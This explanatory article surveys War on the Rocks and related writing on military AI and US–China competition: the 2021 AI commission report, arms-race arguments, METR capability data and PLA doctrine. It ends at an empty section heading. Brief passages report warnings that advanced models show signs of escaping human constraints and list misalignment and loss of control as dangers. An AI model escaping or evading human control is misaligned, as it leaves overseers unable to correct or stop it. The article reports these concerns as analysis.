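# War on the Rocks on AI and US–China Military Competition

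## War on the Rocks and the 2021 AI commission report

War on the Rocks is an American online publication and podcast network on defence and foreign policy. Ryan Evans founded it in 2013. According to War on the Rocks' *Ryan Evans* page, he has worked at think tanks in Washington and London, and as a civilian with a US Army team in Afghanistan. Soldiers, officials and scholars write most of what it publishes, and they debate, among other subjects, how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect the military rivalry between the United States and China. A March 2021 report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (the Commission), which Congress created in 2018, raised most of the questions in this debate.

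### Who writes, and who pays

Evans's stated aim, in a note on the membership page of War on the Rocks, was to "recenter experienced voices" on war and national security. According to the site's *Editorial Guidelines for Pitching and Submitting*, the editors reject about 95 per cent of submissions. They look first for military service, a government career or peer-reviewed publications, and they turn away public relations firms and most students. Articles run from 800 to 2,500 words and must argue for something ("Don't just describe, prescribe"). The editors do not publish news reporting. Readers therefore get short pieces of advocacy by people who know the institutions from inside, which are more useful for learning how a staff officer sees a problem than for settling a disputed fact.

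War on the Rocks has no party line on AI. Its *About* page says, "We do not impose conclusions on our authors or our readers," but it also commits the outlet to "the centrality of fear, honor, and interest" in relations between states, an outlook that suits writers who start from great-power competition. The guidelines suggest that authors in government or the military add a line to their biographies saying that their views are not their employer's. An article is therefore evidence of its author's views, and Evans is responsible only for what he has written or said himself.

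Evans began with a podcast that is still running, and Play Podcasts' *War on the Rocks* listed 334 episodes in 2026. Other shows and a scholarly journal have followed. The journal is the University of Texas' *Texas National Security Review*, which the university and War on the Rocks launched together in 2017. Some podcasts and newsletters are for paying members only. In the newsletter Rewind & Reconnoiter, which War on the Rocks' *Membership Content Preferences* page lists as a weekly, an author revisits an old article and tests how well it has held up. This is particularly useful for AI, where articles date quickly.

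In October 2025, Vincent Carchidi revisited his 2022 arguments that people misread AI by picturing it as humanlike, and that military education on AI should include the study of human cognition. In the interview, *The Evolution of How We Interpret (and Misinterpret) AI*, Carchidi (2025) said that "AI" had since come to mean almost exclusively large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and that defence organisations had to change course suddenly to find uses for them. Most of the interview is available only to members.

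War on the Rocks later received money from the defence industry. BloombergQuint's *Read This If You Want to Sound Smart on National Security*, an older interview with Evans, praised the site for carrying no advertisements in a field full of powerful government contractors. In June 2025 Evans opened Cogs of War, a section on defence technology and industry, with support from one such contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton. Evans (2025) wrote in *Introducing Cogs of War* that the firm supplied "the essential resources" and would help find neglected topics, while War on the Rocks kept "ultimate editorial control". The partnership continued in 2026, and a podcast episode that February named another defence technology firm, Onebrief, as a sponsor.

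None of this shows that a sponsor has shaped an article. But Evans also wrote that publisher and sponsor both believe the American defence industry urgently needs renewal and its military technology must keep an unparalleled edge over rivals. Some writers on AI and China dispute how urgent that contest is, so the section's launch essay was already on one side of the argument.

### What the Commission recommended

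Congress created the Commission to advise on how to advance AI for the country's security and defense. It did so through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, the yearly law that sets US military policy. Congress and the executive branch nominated 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. All 15 reached consensus on the final report, according to the Commission's *Preface*, and they attached draft laws and executive orders so the government could act quickly. The full document is 756 pages long.

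The Commission's members included executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle, as The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* noted. All three companies sell cloud computing, and the Commission asked the government to pay for a national research infrastructure built partly from it. The advice may have been sound, but some of the people giving it worked for companies that could profit from it.

The *Final Report* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence opens with *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, in which Schmidt and Work warned that America was not prepared "to defend or compete in the AI era". The War Zone's *U.S. 'Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete' With China On AI* (2021) took its headline from that line. The report's two parts correspond to defending and competing. "Defending America in the AI Era" covers threats and the government's own use of AI, and "Winning the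 Technology Competition" covers research, talent, chips and allies. The commissioners judged that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change".

The commissioners took it for granted that there was an AI race. When they wrote on the first page of the executive summary that "The race for AI supremacy is not like the space race to the moon," they meant that AI is not a single breakthrough like a stealth bomber, so it has no single finish line. A few pages later they described China as "determined to win this contest", told the US government to "organize to win it", and claimed that advances in AI give large advantages to whoever moves first. If moving first brings little advantage, because others can copy an advance within months, then most of the report's urgency is unjustified. The summary gives no evidence for the first-mover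 advantage.

The Commission said the armed forces should be "AI-ready" by 2025. The definition in its *AI and Warfare* chapter is mostly about people and digital infrastructure rather than robot weapons. Service members would have basic digital skills and the networks and software to use AI in training, exercises and operations. As preliminary steps, a set of readiness goals and the design of a network that every service could use were due by the end of 2021.

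The commissioners' main example of AI's military benefit was targeting. At present, a sensor's data passes through a chain of people before it reaches a weapon. AI would automate some of the middle steps and later connect many sensors and weapons in a web. The commissioners expected AI mostly to complement people in war, and they wanted subordinates to keep acting on a human commander's intent. They criticised the Defense Department for attempting a turn to AI "without urgency" and for still thinking of great-power war as a contest of massed forces and big platforms.

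VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* highlighted a request for $40 billion to expand AI research and open it to more people. The commissioners called this a "modest down payment" and envisioned hundreds of billions in federal spending. The executive summary also calls for spending on AI research outside defence to double every year until it reaches $32 billion in 2026, which implies about $2 billion in 2022.

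The commissioners thought the shortage of skilled people in government was the greatest obstacle to the 2025 goal, so money alone would not achieve it. They proposed a reserve corps of outside experts and a Digital Service Academy, a degree-granting university that would train civilians for government work. They also wanted to make immigration easier for highly skilled people.

Training and running AI models takes processing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. The United States designed many of the best chips but relied almost entirely on foreign factories to make them. The Commission wanted to increase American capacity by developing several domestic sources of advanced chip manufacturing. It also wanted the country to stay "at least two generations" ahead of China, a generation being one step in the shrinking of a chip's circuits. To limit China's capacity, it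 recommended working with allies on export controls, which ban sales abroad or require a licence for them, on the machines that make advanced chips. These controls work only if the other countries that make such machines join in.

The advice on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, drew the most attention before publication. Covering the draft for Reuters in January 2021, Dastin and Dave (2021), in *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*, reported Work's reasoning that such weapons should make fewer mistakes than people do in battle and so cause fewer deaths. In its final report, the commission said that properly tested weapons can comply with the laws of war if a human commander or operator authorises their use. It opposed a global ban, partly because it believed any promise from Russia or China "likely would be empty",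 as quoted in The Next Web's *National security commission led by ex-Google CEO urges US to ignore calls* (2021).

Yet the commissioners urged Washington to affirm publicly that only humans may authorise a nuclear strike, and to seek the same commitment from Moscow and Beijing. They also wanted regular talks with competitors about how AI might make a crisis harder to control, because they feared that unchecked use of autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict nobody intended. Seeking a nuclear commitment is compatible with distrusting a weapons ban, since a government that would cheat on the ban may still want humans to control its own nuclear arsenal. But the summary does not make that argument, and a sceptic could fairly ask why the nuclear promise would be more reliable.

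### Responses in War on the Rocks and elsewhere

In June 2018, before the Commission began work, Evans interviewed the political scientist Michael Horowitz about whether AI would change the military balance of power as much as its promoters claimed (Horowitz and Evans (2018), in *Horns of a Dilemma*). When the Commission published an interim report in November 2019, three regular podcast hosts discussed it in *Can Bryan Pass the Turing Test?* (Marlowe, McGrath and Preble (2019)). They asked where the money would come from, whether authoritarian governments might turn American AI against their own citizens, and whether the United States could keep its secrets while still doing research with Chinese scientists.

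The fullest response in print came six months before the final report and addressed only one proposal, the Digital Service Academy. Harrison Schramm, a retired Navy commander, and Todd Lyons, a retired Marine colonel, backed the academy in *Making a U.S. Digital Service Academy Work* (2020). They expected graduates with a common training to spread AI through the government faster than the uneven efforts of the time. They thought good terms would attract students, but they worried about the teachers, because people at the top of a fast-moving field fall behind once they leave it. So they wanted most of the faculty on fixed terms, perhaps four years, and a campus near a technology centre such as Silicon Valley or Austin. They also wanted careers that move in and out of government, with special pay scales and a reserve scheme that lets people keep their security clearances while they work in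 industry.

Schramm and Lyons were equally definite about how the academy could fail. Rules might cut it off from companies and foreign partners, or a permanent faculty might judge itself by journal articles instead of by problems solved for the government. They answered the objection that short terms weaken institutional memory by saying that long-term research has a place elsewhere in academia. The article relies on the two officers' experience and gives no figures on cost or recruitment. It also calls AI "a mature set of technologies", a description that was odd in September 2020 and seems even more so now.

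After the final report appeared, Evans interviewed both of the Commission's leaders on his podcast. The episode, *Oh My, AI* (Schmidt, Work and Evans, 2021), aired on 12 May 2021 and covered topics from the Commission's work to when Evans could replace his editors with an algorithm. Little else that War on the Rocks published on the final report is easy to trace, and one friendly conversation cannot show how its contributors received the report.

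Other publications were quicker to take sides. Defense One's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) welcomed the report as the start of a national strategy for technology in general. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* criticized it, and argued that it strengthened a belief already common among senior officials of both parties that the United States is in a long struggle with China for global supremacy and could lose.

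### What became of the recommendations

The Commission sent proposals to Congress while it was still working on its final report. Lawmakers put 19 of them into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, its former spokesperson Tara Rigler told The Batch. The count gives a small change in hiring rules the same weight as a new institution, so it is a poor measure of how much of the Commission's strategy Congress adopted.

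The Commission's advice on chips fared best. In August 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip factories in the United States, and that October the government imposed broad controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Many others had pressed for both measures, so it is hard to tell how much the Commission contributed. Part of its nuclear advice also came about in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Federal civilian spending on AI research did not double on the schedule the Commission had recommended.

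Talent, the obstacle the commissioners ranked first, seems to have seen the least progress. Waterman (2025), in *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command as Part of New Approach*, reported that in September 2025 a think tank founded by Schmidt was still asking the Pentagon for a corps of digital specialists. The following year, the department was building AI agents by the hundred thousand and promising an "AI-first" force. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can't Attract & Keep It* argued that the department was neglecting to hire people.

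Since the report, writers in War on the Rocks have disputed three matters that the commissioners treated as more or less settled. The first is whether the United States and China are in an arms race in the strict sense, building up weapons or military spending unusually fast in response to each other, or only competing hard over a technology. The answer also depends on what the countries are competing for. Some authors say it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, though they define it differently. The second is what China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are actually doing with AI, as opposed to what PLA theorists write and American officials fear. The third is whether withholding chips holds China's military back or mainly gives China a reason to make its own.

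## Whether the United States and China are in an AI arms race

People who call the AI contest an arms race usually use the term loosely. The strict definition depends on how fast rivals raise military spending. By that definition, the United States and China were not in an AI arms race in 2021, and in 2026 only the United States had proposed a budget that looked like part of one. But countries can compete dangerously without raising military spending that quickly, and writers in War on the Rocks disagree about what there is to win.

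### Sprinters, marathoners and skeptics

*Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) sorts people who work on AI and national security into three camps to show policymakers what each would have them fund. Joseph Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, where he works on energy and the Indo-Pacific.

Sprinters think AGI, which Webster defines as human-level intelligence, is close. They expect AGI to make the country that leads more productive, with each gain feeding further gains, so that soon nobody can catch up. Webster puts Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk in this camp. All three stand to benefit from enthusiasm about AGI, but Webster warns against dismissing the view for that reason. AI progress had repeatedly exceeded experts' forecasts, and some national security specialists, such as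 Ben Buchanan, hold the same view on technical grounds.

If the race is a sprint to AGI, Washington should build data centres and power supplies as fast as it can, hoard advanced chips and actively hinder China's AGI work. It should also guard sites such as Spruce Pine in North Carolina, a source of ultra-pure quartz for chipmaking. To pay for this, it might cut or scrap the next-generation fighter and attack submarine. If AGI then failed to arrive, the United States would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars and neglected its other weapons while China secured its industrial lead.

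Marathoners expect AI to spread unevenly, one sector at a time, and perhaps never to become AGI. Webster calls them the dominant camp among experts in both countries. They think a country gains power by using a technology widely, so running models for users (inference) matters more than training better ones. They would build smaller data centres near users instead of giant training campuses, and power them at first with solar panels, batteries and natural gas. They would also recruit talent from abroad, especially India. Webster is vague about the risk if the marathoners are wrong, but the obvious one is that a country following their strategy would come second in a contest that can be won only once.

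Skeptics think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all. Webster names Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Gary Marcus among them. Their best evidence is that organisations are slow to put AI to real use, as in past technology bubbles. They would pay for AI only where the benefit is beyond dispute and spend more on ships and long-range weapons, which America will need in greater numbers as its edge in quality shrinks. If they are wrong, the United States must accept Chinese dominance or spend more on catching up than either of the other camps would have spent at the start.

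Webster considers the skeptics' course the riskiest. He points out that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell 280-fold in under two years. This is fast progress, but it also slightly supports the skeptics' case, because a latecomer who can still buy or copy a capability loses less by waiting when its cost falls that quickly.

Webster recommends the marathon approach "for now" because AI is already useful, AGI looked unlikely in the near term when he wrote, and the approach lets spending rise or fall as the evidence changes. He would allow some preparation for a sprint, such as groundwork for a government-scale data centre campus.

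This hedge works only if the warning comes in time. Webster argues against the skeptics that people recognise advances in AI late, but the same point applies to marathoners waiting for the signal to sprint. He also combines the belief that AGI is near with the belief that whoever gets it first will stay ahead. If Chinese developers trail by only months, as later measurements suggest, AGI could come soon without giving anyone a lasting monopoly, a view that fits none of the three camps.

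### Webster's forecasts in late 2026

The judgement that AGI was unlikely soon has held up less well than the rest of the article. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put this length, for largely software tasks, at about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours for the public models of late 2026. It was doubling about every 3.6 months, and another year at that pace would bring it to roughly 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

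METR also found evidence for the sprinters' idea that AI progress speeds up further progress. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Military staffs have fewer well-specified tasks than software engineers do, so these results are better evidence of how fast better models will arrive than of how soon an army will benefit.

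The researcher Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also saw about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Both outcomes are higher bars than Webster's human-level intelligence. Such a chance of something like the sprinters' scenario within little more than two years, even from someone with a late median date, is a good reason to do more of the preparation that Webster treated as optional.

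Webster also saw little public evidence that Beijing regarded an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat. China was building fewer AI data centres than the United States, many of those were reportedly unused, and its officials cared more about adoption. He made an exception for the Chinese developer DeepSeek and acknowledged that the state might be pursuing AGI in secret.

More public evidence of Chinese alarm about AI appeared in November 2026, when Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential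 risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But a government that fears uncontrollable AI is not necessarily racing to build it, and might prefer that nobody build it. New data centres would be better evidence of a Chinese sprint than the essay is.

### Theft and loss of control

If the sprinters have a fair chance of being right, the models are worth stealing. Jason Ross Arnold (2025), a political scientist who has written books on government secrecy, argued in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that American laboratories were nowhere near ready for a determined foreign intelligence service. He relied heavily on an April 2025 report by the firm Gladstone AI. Its investigators described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre, and a way to work out a small model's design from the power its hardware draws.

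Amodei had proposed a law requiring laboratories to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold thought this useful but beside the point, since disclosure does not stop spies. Arnold wanted stricter rules for more dangerous models. Low-risk models would stay unregulated, while developers of intermediate-risk models would have to run safety evaluations and keep certain assets secret. The most dangerous models would require government-audited data centres, security clearances for staff, and a classification system that treats the models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

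Arnold asserts, without much argument, that China could gain a "strategic monopoly on global power" by reaching advanced AGI first. The advice doesn't depend on that claim. Secure data centres take years to build, so a government that waits until it is sure about AGI will start too late, and a marathoner could accept that reasoning. It is harder to decide which models are high risk. Arnold's criteria include autonomous decision-making and strategic planning, which developers now sell to ordinary customers as features of AI agents. Classifying such models would slow the adoption that marathoners want.

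Arnold counts loss of control among the dangers, along with misalignment, meaning that an AI system does not do what its makers intend. But Arnold calls the prospect of China getting there first "at least as important", and most of the remedies are meant to prevent theft and would do little about a model that its own developer could not control. Webster does not consider loss of control. The harms he attributes to a failed sprint are wasted money and a stronger China, and he mentions AI "doomerism" only as something that can benefit technology magnates. His sprint would look much worse if the winner might lose control of the AI it built.

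### The spending test

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, makes the strict case against the term "arms race". Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, published it as a policy essay, separate from the research articles, in the Texas National Security Review, a sister publication of War on the Rocks. The journal began as a joint project of War on the Rocks and the University of Texas. Announcing the partnership in *National Security, Texas-Style*, Evans (2017) called War on the Rocks the "Washington-based action arm" of the university's security network. Today the university system funds the journal and the university's press publishes it.

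Scharre took his test for an arms race from Michael Wallace, who wrote in 1979 that the military spending of two or more nations must grow abnormally fast at the same time, driven by competition between their militaries rather than by domestic politics. The rivals must also have closely linked foreign and defence policies and roughly comparable strength, which Scharre thought was arguably true of the United States and China. But their military spending did not meet the condition for growth. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 25.

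The American budget request for 2021 was nowhere near that. The Department of Defense's *DOD Releases Fiscal Year 2021 Budget Proposal* (2020) lists $841 million for AI in a total of $705.4 billion:

$841 million ÷ $705.4 billion ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12 per cent.

Wallace's question is about growth rather than share, but growth was tiny too, with the total up 0.1 per cent on the year before. According to the Department of Defense, AI funding rose by 7.8 per cent, which is only about $60 million because the base was so small. China's defence budget has grown by 7 to 8 per cent a year since 2016, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China raises defence budget by 7% for 2026* (2026). That is above Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold, even before allowing for inflation.

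The 0.12 per cent figure understates military AI spending because it covers only what the Pentagon labelled as AI. The same release lists another $1.7 billion for autonomy, and AI software in a fighter or surveillance system is usually funded from that programme's own budget. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, showed that this scattered autonomy funding added up to $13.4 billion. Counting all of it as AI would overstate AI spending, since it includes remotely operated machines that may have no AI in them.

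Scharre used a broader estimate of $5 billion for AI research and development in 2020, which was about 0.7 per cent of the budget and six times the amount labelled as AI spending. His conclusion still holds with this higher figure. For AI alone to raise a $705 billion budget by 10 per cent, the Pentagon would have had to add $70 billion in AI spending in a single year.

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for increases on nearly that scale. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported a request of $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, which had $225.9 million the year before. Close to $30 billion more would go to AI supercomputers and the infrastructure to run them, according to DefenseScoop. The whole request came to $1.5 trillion, a rise of 42 per cent, according to *$1.5 Trillion Budget Request Prioritizes Service Members,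 Modernization* (2026) from the Department of War, the Pentagon's new name.

Wallace's definition requires both sides to speed up together, and they have not. The United States passes the growth test only if the count includes $350 billion in mandatory funding, which is outside the regular annual budget, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Without that money the rise falls to single digits. Senators were also much less keen on the drone office, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* offers it only an additional $3 billion. China planned to raise its defence budget by 7 per cent in 2026, a slightly smaller rise than the year before.

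### Unsafe systems without an arms race

Scharre still saw risks in the competition. He called it a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond and everyone may end up worse off. This can happen even if neither side is ahead, as long as each fears falling behind. PLA writers often believe that their side is behind.

One danger is that if one side lets machines decide faster than people can, the other may feel it has to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. Scharre compared this to financial markets, where automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators can halt trading until prices settle, but nobody has that power over two armed forces, and leaders might struggle to stop a war that moves faster than they can give orders.

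The other danger is that fear of losing leads militaries to skimp on testing. Scharre's most detailed example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. But the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. The case shows that a military under schedule pressure will cut tests, but it is weaker evidence that competition with China would create that pressure.

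Scharre advised governments to avoid talk of an AI arms race because it could encourage rivals to take shortcuts. The Commission told Washington to win the contest but also called for more rigorous testing. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later ordered AI into a range of military systems, he called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Lawfare, which quoted the order, took "alignment" to mean alignment between humans and AI.

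### The contest over adoption

In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre described the rivalry as an "adoption competition" and said AI made up roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget. On this view, the winner will be the military that better adopts a technology available to both. This is close to Webster's marathon comparison, and War on the Rocks had already published an older version of the same argument.

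In *The Faultline Between Futurists and Traditionalists in National Security*, Meyers and Jackson (2021) described two groups who were talking past each other. Futurists believed that mastery of new technologies would decide the contest with China. Traditionalists thought that technology was only one means to security and prosperity, and that its military effects were often exaggerated. They could cite research that found cyber weapons had surprisingly little effect on the fighting in Ukraine and Syria. Meyers and Jackson wanted experiments and wargames that both groups would accept as evidence.

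Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drones, replied in *National Security Needs Both Futurists and Traditionalists* (2021) that this was "a false choice", since technology and the other sources of national power reinforce each other. Kallenborn even defended some hype, because it gets people to ask what a new weapon could do. The example was the tank, which French commanders in the Second World War used to support infantry, while Germany built its strategy around it. That example supports the traditionalists at least as much, because France also had tanks and lost because of how it used them. Neither article discusses losing control of AI.

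The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy is an attempt to force adoption from the top. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* explained that the strategy set up seven lead projects, including one on drone swarms and another on AI agents for planning and battle management. Every service and command had thirty days to name at least three projects of its own modeled on these. A board meets monthly to remove obstacles and can waive any requirement not set by law. The processes the strategy is meant to speed up include testing, where Scharre feared shortcuts.

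*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) suggests that orders of this kind have a poor record. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer writing for the Carnegie Endowment, used autonomous drones as a case study of eight kinds of barrier, from technical limits and military culture to factories and oversight. In 2023 the Pentagon promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years through its Replicator programme. By August 2025 it had delivered hundreds, most of them a model that costs about $100,000 and had struggled in Ukraine. Officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy. They said the money came through the individual services, which insisted on their usual contracts and helped choose the aircraft.

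Software has spread faster. Steckler quotes an official's figures for Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system. Analysts could process fewer than 100 targets a day without it, 1,000 once it could recognise objects in images, and 5,000 after Anthropic's model Claude was added. American forces then struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran. Steckler judges that this brought neither strategic success nor a new way of fighting. Measuring adoption by the number of targets processed would not have shown that.

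Steckler would keep testing but modernise it, partly because soldiers will not use systems they distrust. If so, the shortcuts that Scharre feared could slow adoption as well as cause accidents. Steckler expects a major war with China to remove most of the other barriers, but perhaps too late, since factories and training take time to change. SpektreWorks, a firm with perhaps fifteen employees, is an encouraging exception. In the summer of 2025 it won a $30 million contract for a cheap attack drone that its engineers had copied from an Iranian design, and American forces were flying the drone in combat less than a year later.

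## How the Chinese military plans to use AI

The PLA expects the next form of war to be intelligentized warfare, in which AI and autonomous systems are central. It calls the current form informationized warfare, in which the side that controls information and networks wins. As of 2024, the PLA had released no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war (Bresnick 2024, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*), so contributors to War on the Rocks have had to piece its plans together from newspapers, books and journals. Their conclusions have depended heavily on which of these they read.

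### Paralyse first, destroy second

Michael Dahm (2020), a retired US Navy intelligence officer, argued in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* that AI would serve the PLA's existing strategy of systems confrontation. This strategy treats a modern force as a system of sensors, command posts and weapons held together by information. The PLA would first crash the enemy's networks, by physical attack and other means, and then use long-range precision weapons to destroy units that could no longer work together. If the attack on the networks went well enough, the precision strikes might hardly be necessary.

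Dahm thought American analysts paid too much attention to the second step, which involves drones and lethal strikes. The PLA was concentrating on the first step, and wanted AI to find the few points whose loss would paralyse everything else. Dahm reasoned that only AI could analyse and attack military networks in real time, because they are vast and AI will probably run them in future.

Dahm also disputed the official English version of China's 2019 defence white paper, which describes war as evolving "towards informationized warfare", with intelligent warfare "on the horizon". He read the Chinese text as describing a change within informationized warfare, from which intelligentized warfare is starting to emerge. His reading is debatable, because the Chinese phrase he quotes ordinarily means "evolving towards informationized war", as in the official English. He had better evidence for continuity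 between the two kinds of warfare from PLA authors, several of whom described intelligentized warfare as a highly developed form of informationized warfare that still depends on data moving through networks.

Many of these authors wrote in PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. Dahm treated their articles as an officially approved debate, not as orders. One article from January 2020 forecast four kinds of autonomous operation. Swarms of drones would overwhelm defences with their numbers. Weapons would lie hidden near an important target until someone activated them. Mobile autonomous forces would carry out large-scale strikes at long range. The article did not explain the fourth kind, "cognitive control", but other PLA authors wrote about perceiving and deciding faster than the enemy.

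PLA theorists also treat war as a science whose outcomes they can calculate. They hope to make command decisions in advance and build them into the plan, so that a unit or machine that loses contact with headquarters can still follow it. AI would do much of the calculating. The PLA would then depend less on communications in battle, but it would rely more on the plan's assumptions about an enemy who is also adapting.

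All the military scholars Dahm cited believed China was well behind the United States. PLA articles such as "The Quiet Rise of an Artificial Intelligence Arms Race" presented the Americans as bent on dominance and cited the Commission's early findings as proof. They used "arms race" in the loose sense. The Commission, meanwhile, was pointing to China's ambitions to justify American urgency, so officials on each side could cite the other's documents as evidence.

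Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found the same pessimism in 59 Chinese journal papers from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. The papers raised concerns about scarce military data, inadequate sensors, weak testing and systems that commanders could not trust. Some of the writers may have known little about secret programmes, and censorship may have removed the bluntest criticism. Engineers who want money for AI also have a reason to write that China is behind.

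### Winning by acting on minds

Koichiro Takagi, an officer in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, argued in *New Tech, New Concepts* (2022) that the core of intelligentized warfare was to directly control the will of the enemy, from presidents and commanders to ordinary citizens. An invasion of Taiwan would be difficult and could bring in the United States, so a way to win without conventional war would appeal to Beijing. The PLA has a broader term, "cognitive domain operations", which Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2019) defined in *Cognitive Domain Operations* as using information to influence how an adversary thinks, from public opinion in peacetime to decisions in war.

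In an example from a book by the Chinese strategist Pang Hongliang, a tiny machine, perhaps disguised as a small animal, slips into a leader's room and waits. At the right moment, it threatens the leader or the leader's family with weapons, drugs or some future form of mind control, and projects demands as text, voice or images. Meanwhile, false news prepares the public for the leader's change of policy.

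Takagi acknowledged that Pang's book was one man's work, not an official plan, but still gave it weight because Pang had been proposing intelligentized warfare since 2004 and the government adopted the concept in a 2019 white paper. That inference is weak because the white paper adopted a term, and nothing in it shows that Beijing also adopted Pang's methods.

Takagi also had doubts, suggesting that AI might be like either the tank or the bomber. The tank, which Kallenborn also used as an example, helped Germany defeat France quickly in 1940. In the 1920s, the Italian theorist Giulio Douhet expected bombers to terrify citizens into demanding peace, but Takagi wrote that no country surrendered because of strategic bombing in the Second World War.

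Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. Of the 132 that dealt with AI, 40 discussed its use in military decisions and 27 discussed unmanned weapons. Only 14 discussed cognitive operations, and 10 covered battlefield awareness. Many of the PLA authors also warned of weapons escaping control, biased training data and accidental escalation, so they were less naive about AI than some American experts had supposed.

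In March 2026 War on the Rocks asked Takagi to revisit the 2022 article. In *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan*, Takagi (2026) judged that practical uses of AI dominated and that the boldest ideas, such as intimidating or manipulating top leaders, "remain largely theoretical". PLA authors mostly discussed cognitive operations as mass persuasion. Takagi also complained that people mistake China's aim for "mind control", a misunderstanding the 2022 article had partly encouraged.

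Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, also found mostly practical aims when they reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 publications for *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*. The PLA intended to use AI to strengthen its kill chains, the steps from finding a target to striking it. Logistics was another frequent subject. Counts like these measure only what officers discuss openly, so a rare subject may still matter a great deal in secret planning.

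In *Total War on Taipei*, two other RAND researchers, Howard Wang and Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2026), described an article from the March 2025 issue of *Military Art*. The journal is the PLA's leading internal journal of theory and circulates only in restricted military channels. The article proposes "all-domain megacity incapacitation warfare", a way to take a large city by breaking its people's will to fight. It never names Taipei, but its references to outside intervention and to China's legal claim leave little doubt that Taipei is the intended target.

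The plan has three lines of effort:

- A blockade would cut off supplies and information. Jamming, cyberattacks and AI deepfakes would disrupt military systems, news networks and social media.
- Precision strikes and special forces would kill commanders and disable substations, runways and sewage works. They would spare power plants and reservoirs, which China would need after the war.
- Cognitive attacks would use deepfakes and personalised feeds to persuade residents that Beijing's cause is just and their own leaders are corrupt.

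In the strategy Dahm described, the PLA attacks the information an enemy force needs to operate. In the one Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga describe, the PLA treats the whole city as the system to attack and uses military action mainly to change minds. They regard this as a significant shift and want American wargames to stop treating Taiwan's will to fight as fixed.

The article is consistent with most of Takagi's 2026 conclusions. Propaganda aimed at a besieged city is mass persuasion, and no part of the plan requires controlling a leader's brain. But the article gives persuasion a far more decisive role than Takagi found in the newspaper, calling it the "optimal means" of taking the city.

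The plan is not doctrine. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga would look for signs of its adoption in exercises focused on Taiwan and in continued spending on cognitive warfare. The plan also has problems they do not discuss. It would disrupt the social media services needed to carry its messages, so much of the persuasion might have to happen before the attack. And people who have just lost their electricity and sewage treatment may not become more favorable to the government responsible, which was also a problem with Douhet's theory.

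### The commander's final authority

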